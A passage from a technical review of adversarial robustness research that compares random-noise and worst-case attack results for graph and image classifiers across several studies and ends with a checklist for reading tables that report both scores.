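| AirGNN | 73.5% | 53.7% | 68.2% |
| Parseval regularisation | 72.9% | 55.3% | 68.6% |
| GCORN | 77.1% | 57.6% | 71.1% |

The six networks rank in the same order under the larger noise as under PGD. On the other four data sets, the correlation between these two columns ranges from 0.77 to 0.94. GCORN ranks first in all 15 comparisons (two noise levels and PGD on each of five data sets).

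But in the table, PGD did less damage to the ordinary network than random noise did. The network classified 41.7% of nodes correctly under the larger noise and 54.1% under PGD, and the order was the same on all five data sets. A worst-case attack cannot do less damage than random noise with the same budget, so either the two tests had different budgets or PGD was far from the worst case.

The tests use different perturbation budgets. Noise with τ = 1 on Cora's 1,433 features changes each node by an ℓ2 distance of about √1,433, or 38. For PGD, the paper gives a perturbation rate of 15%, which isn't a distance. A third test, the sampled estimate of expected vulnerability, limits the change to each node to 10. PGD may also have been a weak attack, but these numbers aren't enough to tell. The table supports the claim that the two rankings agree, but it doesn't show how much worse the worst case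 is than the average.

GCORN's results are less uniform against Nettack, which attacks individual nodes. It leads on three data sets and trails the best defence by 0.9 points on the other two. With only 40 target nodes, each node accounts for 2.5 points, so neither deficit means much.

The sampled estimates can miss a difference that PGD reveals. Abbahaddou and colleagues report nearly identical estimates for GCORN and two other networks on three data sets of molecules and proteins, where the task is to label whole graphs. But under PGD, GCORN scored 7 to 9 points higher than the ordinary network on the same data sets.

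The number of draws may contribute to this. The paper uses 100 per graph, partly because the estimate on Cora hardly varied between runs after about 40 draws. But a stable estimate can still miss rare failures. The paper gives a formula for the number of draws needed to hit a ball of a given size inside the neighbourhood. For a single node with 1,433 features and a ball with 99% of the neighbourhood's radius, about 5.4 million draws are needed for a 95% chance of hitting the ball once.

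The rankings agree for graph networks but not for the networks of Robey and colleagues, probably because the studies compared different kinds of network. The graph defences change the architecture or constrain the weights, which tends to make a network less sensitive to perturbations in general. Training on randomly drawn perturbations can remove the failures those perturbations cause and leave others in place. If this explanation is right, a correlation measured on the first kind of network will not hold for a pool that includes the second kind.

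*Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) finds that a spectral robustness score for ImageNet networks correlates with errors under gradient attacks and with errors under white noise and blur. This is only indirect evidence that the two kinds of error are correlated, because two quantities that correlate with a third need not correlate with each other. If both correlations have size r, the correlation between the two kinds of error could be as low as 2r² − 1, which is negative when r is below 0.71.

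### The worst-case ranking changes with the budget

The worst-case ranking is itself not fixed. Bosman, Berger and colleagues, in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, measured it without relying on attacks. They used formal verifiers to estimate each image's critical ε. This is the largest ℓ∞ budget at which the network provably keeps the correct label. The share of images with a critical ε below some budget is the worst-case vulnerability at that budget, so one set of measurements gives the whole curve. (The curve leaves out images that the network misclassifies to begin with.)

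A binary search over 200 budgets between 0.001 and 0.399 estimated the critical ε, so the results are lower bounds on a grid with steps of 0.002. For 12 conventionally trained networks on handwritten digits, a timeout or memory error left a gap wider than one step in only about 3% of 2,301 cases. In the main configuration, one image took about three and a half hours of processor time on average.

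Two of these networks change places as the budget grows:

| Network | Provably robust at ε = 0.012 | Provably robust at ε = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| net | 100% | 49% |
| relu_4_1024 | 93% | 66% |

The two networks swap rank between the first budget and the second, so any correlation between average-case and worst-case scores holds only for the budget at which it was measured.

Bosman and colleagues also checked whether the same images are fragile in different networks. The Spearman correlation between two networks' critical ε values averaged 0.55 on training images and 0.39 on test images, where it ranged from 0.13 to 0.72. An image that is hard to attack in one network may be easy to attack in another, so anyone listing fragile inputs has to test the network they intend to use.

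The study didn't test random perturbations, so it can't show how the critical ε relates to the local failure rate. Its data set would be good for testing this relationship, at least for small networks. For the CIFAR-10 networks, the verifier solved no queries for 19% to 62% of test images, depending on the network.

### Whether training for one improves the other

*PRBench* concludes that adversarial training improves robustness to random perturbations "for free", but that training on random perturbations does not improve adversarial robustness. The second claim is well supported. A CIFAR-10 network trained on uniform noise had an accuracy of 0.05% under 20-step PGD, and the noise-trained networks scored near zero under AutoAttack on all the data sets. Robey and colleagues' results on handwritten digits are a partial exception, since training with a tolerance raised accuracy under PGD from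 0.01% to 26%, but PGD training raised it to 94%.

The first half depends on how one counts images that the network gets wrong without any perturbation. *PRBench* leaves them out of its scores for random perturbations but counts them as errors in its scores under attack. Multiplying the published score by the ordinary accuracy gives the share of all test images that the network classifies correctly and keeps correct on at least 99% of draws:

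| Training (CIFAR-10, ResNet18) | Accuracy without perturbation | Robust to 99% of draws, among correctly classified images | The same, among all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 89.82% | 85.2% |
| On uniform noise | 94.17% | 94.90% | 89.4% |
| With a tolerance ρ | 89.91% | 92.56% | 83.2% |
| On PGD attacks | 83.83% | 98.01% | 82.2% |

The PGD-trained network comes first by one count and last by the other.

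*PRBench* defends its choice by arguing that a network should get no credit for robustness on an image that it keeps misclassifying under perturbation. This is right, but it isn't an objection to the score of Robey and colleagues, which requires the correct label and so already counts such an image as a failure. One of the works that *PRBench* quotes in its support says that a misclassified image should have a robustness of zero, which is an argument for keeping such images in the count.

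Counting only the images a network classifies correctly without perturbation shows how perturbations affect its correct answers. A camera designer wants to know how often the system is right, so all images should count. With uniform noise of up to 0.03, the noise-trained network gives the right label on at least 93% of draws over all images, compared with about 84% for the PGD-trained one.

Larger noise reverses this. At a budget of 0.12, the noise-trained network falls to about 66%, while the PGD-trained one is still at about 80%. Adversarial training also holds up better against kinds of noise the designer didn't expect. Under Gaussian noise at a scale of 0.1, the network trained on uniform noise keeps 67.4% of its correct labels, while the PGD-trained one keeps 94.5%.

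*PRBench* offers the "bold hypothesis" that there may be little practical need for training methods aimed at random perturbations. Yet training on noise appears to be the better choice for a designer whose sensor noise is small and well understood. It took 3 seconds per pass through the data, the same as ordinary training, while PGD training took 30. It also lowered accuracy by less than one point, compared with eleven for PGD training. The hypothesis is more convincing where the noise is large or unknown, or where an attack is possible.

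A compromise method in the benchmark uses PGD to look for the adversarial example with the largest region of failures around it, then trains on that example. It reached 86.35% accuracy without perturbation and 44.01% under AutoAttack, compared with 83.83% and 46.34% for ordinary PGD training, but each pass took 160 seconds. Zhang and colleagues' probabilistic adversarial training also consistently improved robustness to random perturbations.

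*Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (2026) injects noise into a network's hidden layers and finds that standard adversarial training still gives more robustness to attacks than the noise does. In the first convolutional layer, noise that is independent between neurons works better against weak and moderate attacks, while correlated noise generally works better against non-adversarial changes to the input.

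### A case where one kind of robustness costs the other

Some changes to training push the two scores in opposite directions. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality*, changed how strongly individual units in a network specialise in one class. Their selectivity index compares a unit's average activity for its favourite class, a, with its average activity for all the others, b:

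selectivity = (a − b) / (a + b)

A unit with an average activity of 3 for dogs and 1 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.5. Adding a multiple of the average selectivity to the training loss can make a network more or less selective.

Researchers trained 20 ResNet18 networks for each setting on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. Lowering selectivity raised accuracy on corrupted images from 13.5% to 17% at the best setting, but it reduced accuracy under two gradient attacks, the one-step fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent (PGD), with an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255. The relation also held in reverse. PGD training made networks more selective, while a training method known to help with corruptions made them less selective.

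Their explanation is that the units of a less selective network respond to perturbations more consistently from image to image, which an attacker can exploit. In such networks, a perturbation also changes the early layers in more independent directions, and attacks increase the number of directions much more than corruptions do.

This result is compatible with *PRBench*, where adversarial training helps with both kinds of robustness, because the two works mean different things by the average case. Leavitt and Morcos use a fixed set of corruptions such as blur, which can move an image far outside the neighbourhood that the attack searches. Their result shows a trade-off between resisting corruptions and resisting attacks, but it is not evidence about random and worst-case perturbations within the same budget.

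### Checking a table that reports both scores

Most of the confusion in these results comes from a few details that are easy to check.

1. **Is the budget the same for both tests?** If accuracy under attack is higher than accuracy under noise, as for the ordinary graph network on Cora, the budgets differ or the attack is weak. Several budgets are better than one. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) recommends a curve of robustness against perturbation size, because a result at a single ε is incomplete.

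2. **Is the metric the same?** Noise from an ℓ2 ball and an attack in an ℓ∞ box with the same ε are different tests. Robustness in one metric also says little about another. In *Auto-ART* (2026), ten networks from a public robustness ranking scored on average 23.5 points lower when the worst of several metrics counted instead of ℓ∞ alone.

3. **Do both tests count the same failures on the same images?** Look for whether a failure is a changed label or a wrong one, and whether the images that the network gets wrong without any perturbation are in both scores, in one or in neither. On CIFAR-10, this choice alone moved PGD training from first place to last.

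4. **Did someone adapt the attack to the defence?** The network with 41.79% under PGD and 0% under Carlini–Wagner shows what a single standard attack can miss. More steps should barely change the result. Even a collection of strong attacks leaves an unknown gap to the worst case, as *Adversarial Frontiers* points out.

5. **How certain are the numbers?** For random perturbations, the table should give the number of draws per input and an upper confidence bound on the failure rate. The number of inputs matters as well. An accuracy of 50% has a standard error of half a point on 10,000 images and 5 points on 100. Bosman and colleagues found no significant difference in robustness between training and test images, but with about 100 images in each group, their test would usually miss a difference of less than about 19 points. In *PRBench*, the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network was 25 points less accurate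 under 20-step PGD on test images than on training images.

6. **Are there results for individual inputs?** A robust accuracy of 90% says nothing about the inputs that are easiest to attack, as *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) notes. Someone who has to protect particular inputs needs the failure count and the smallest successful attack for each of them.
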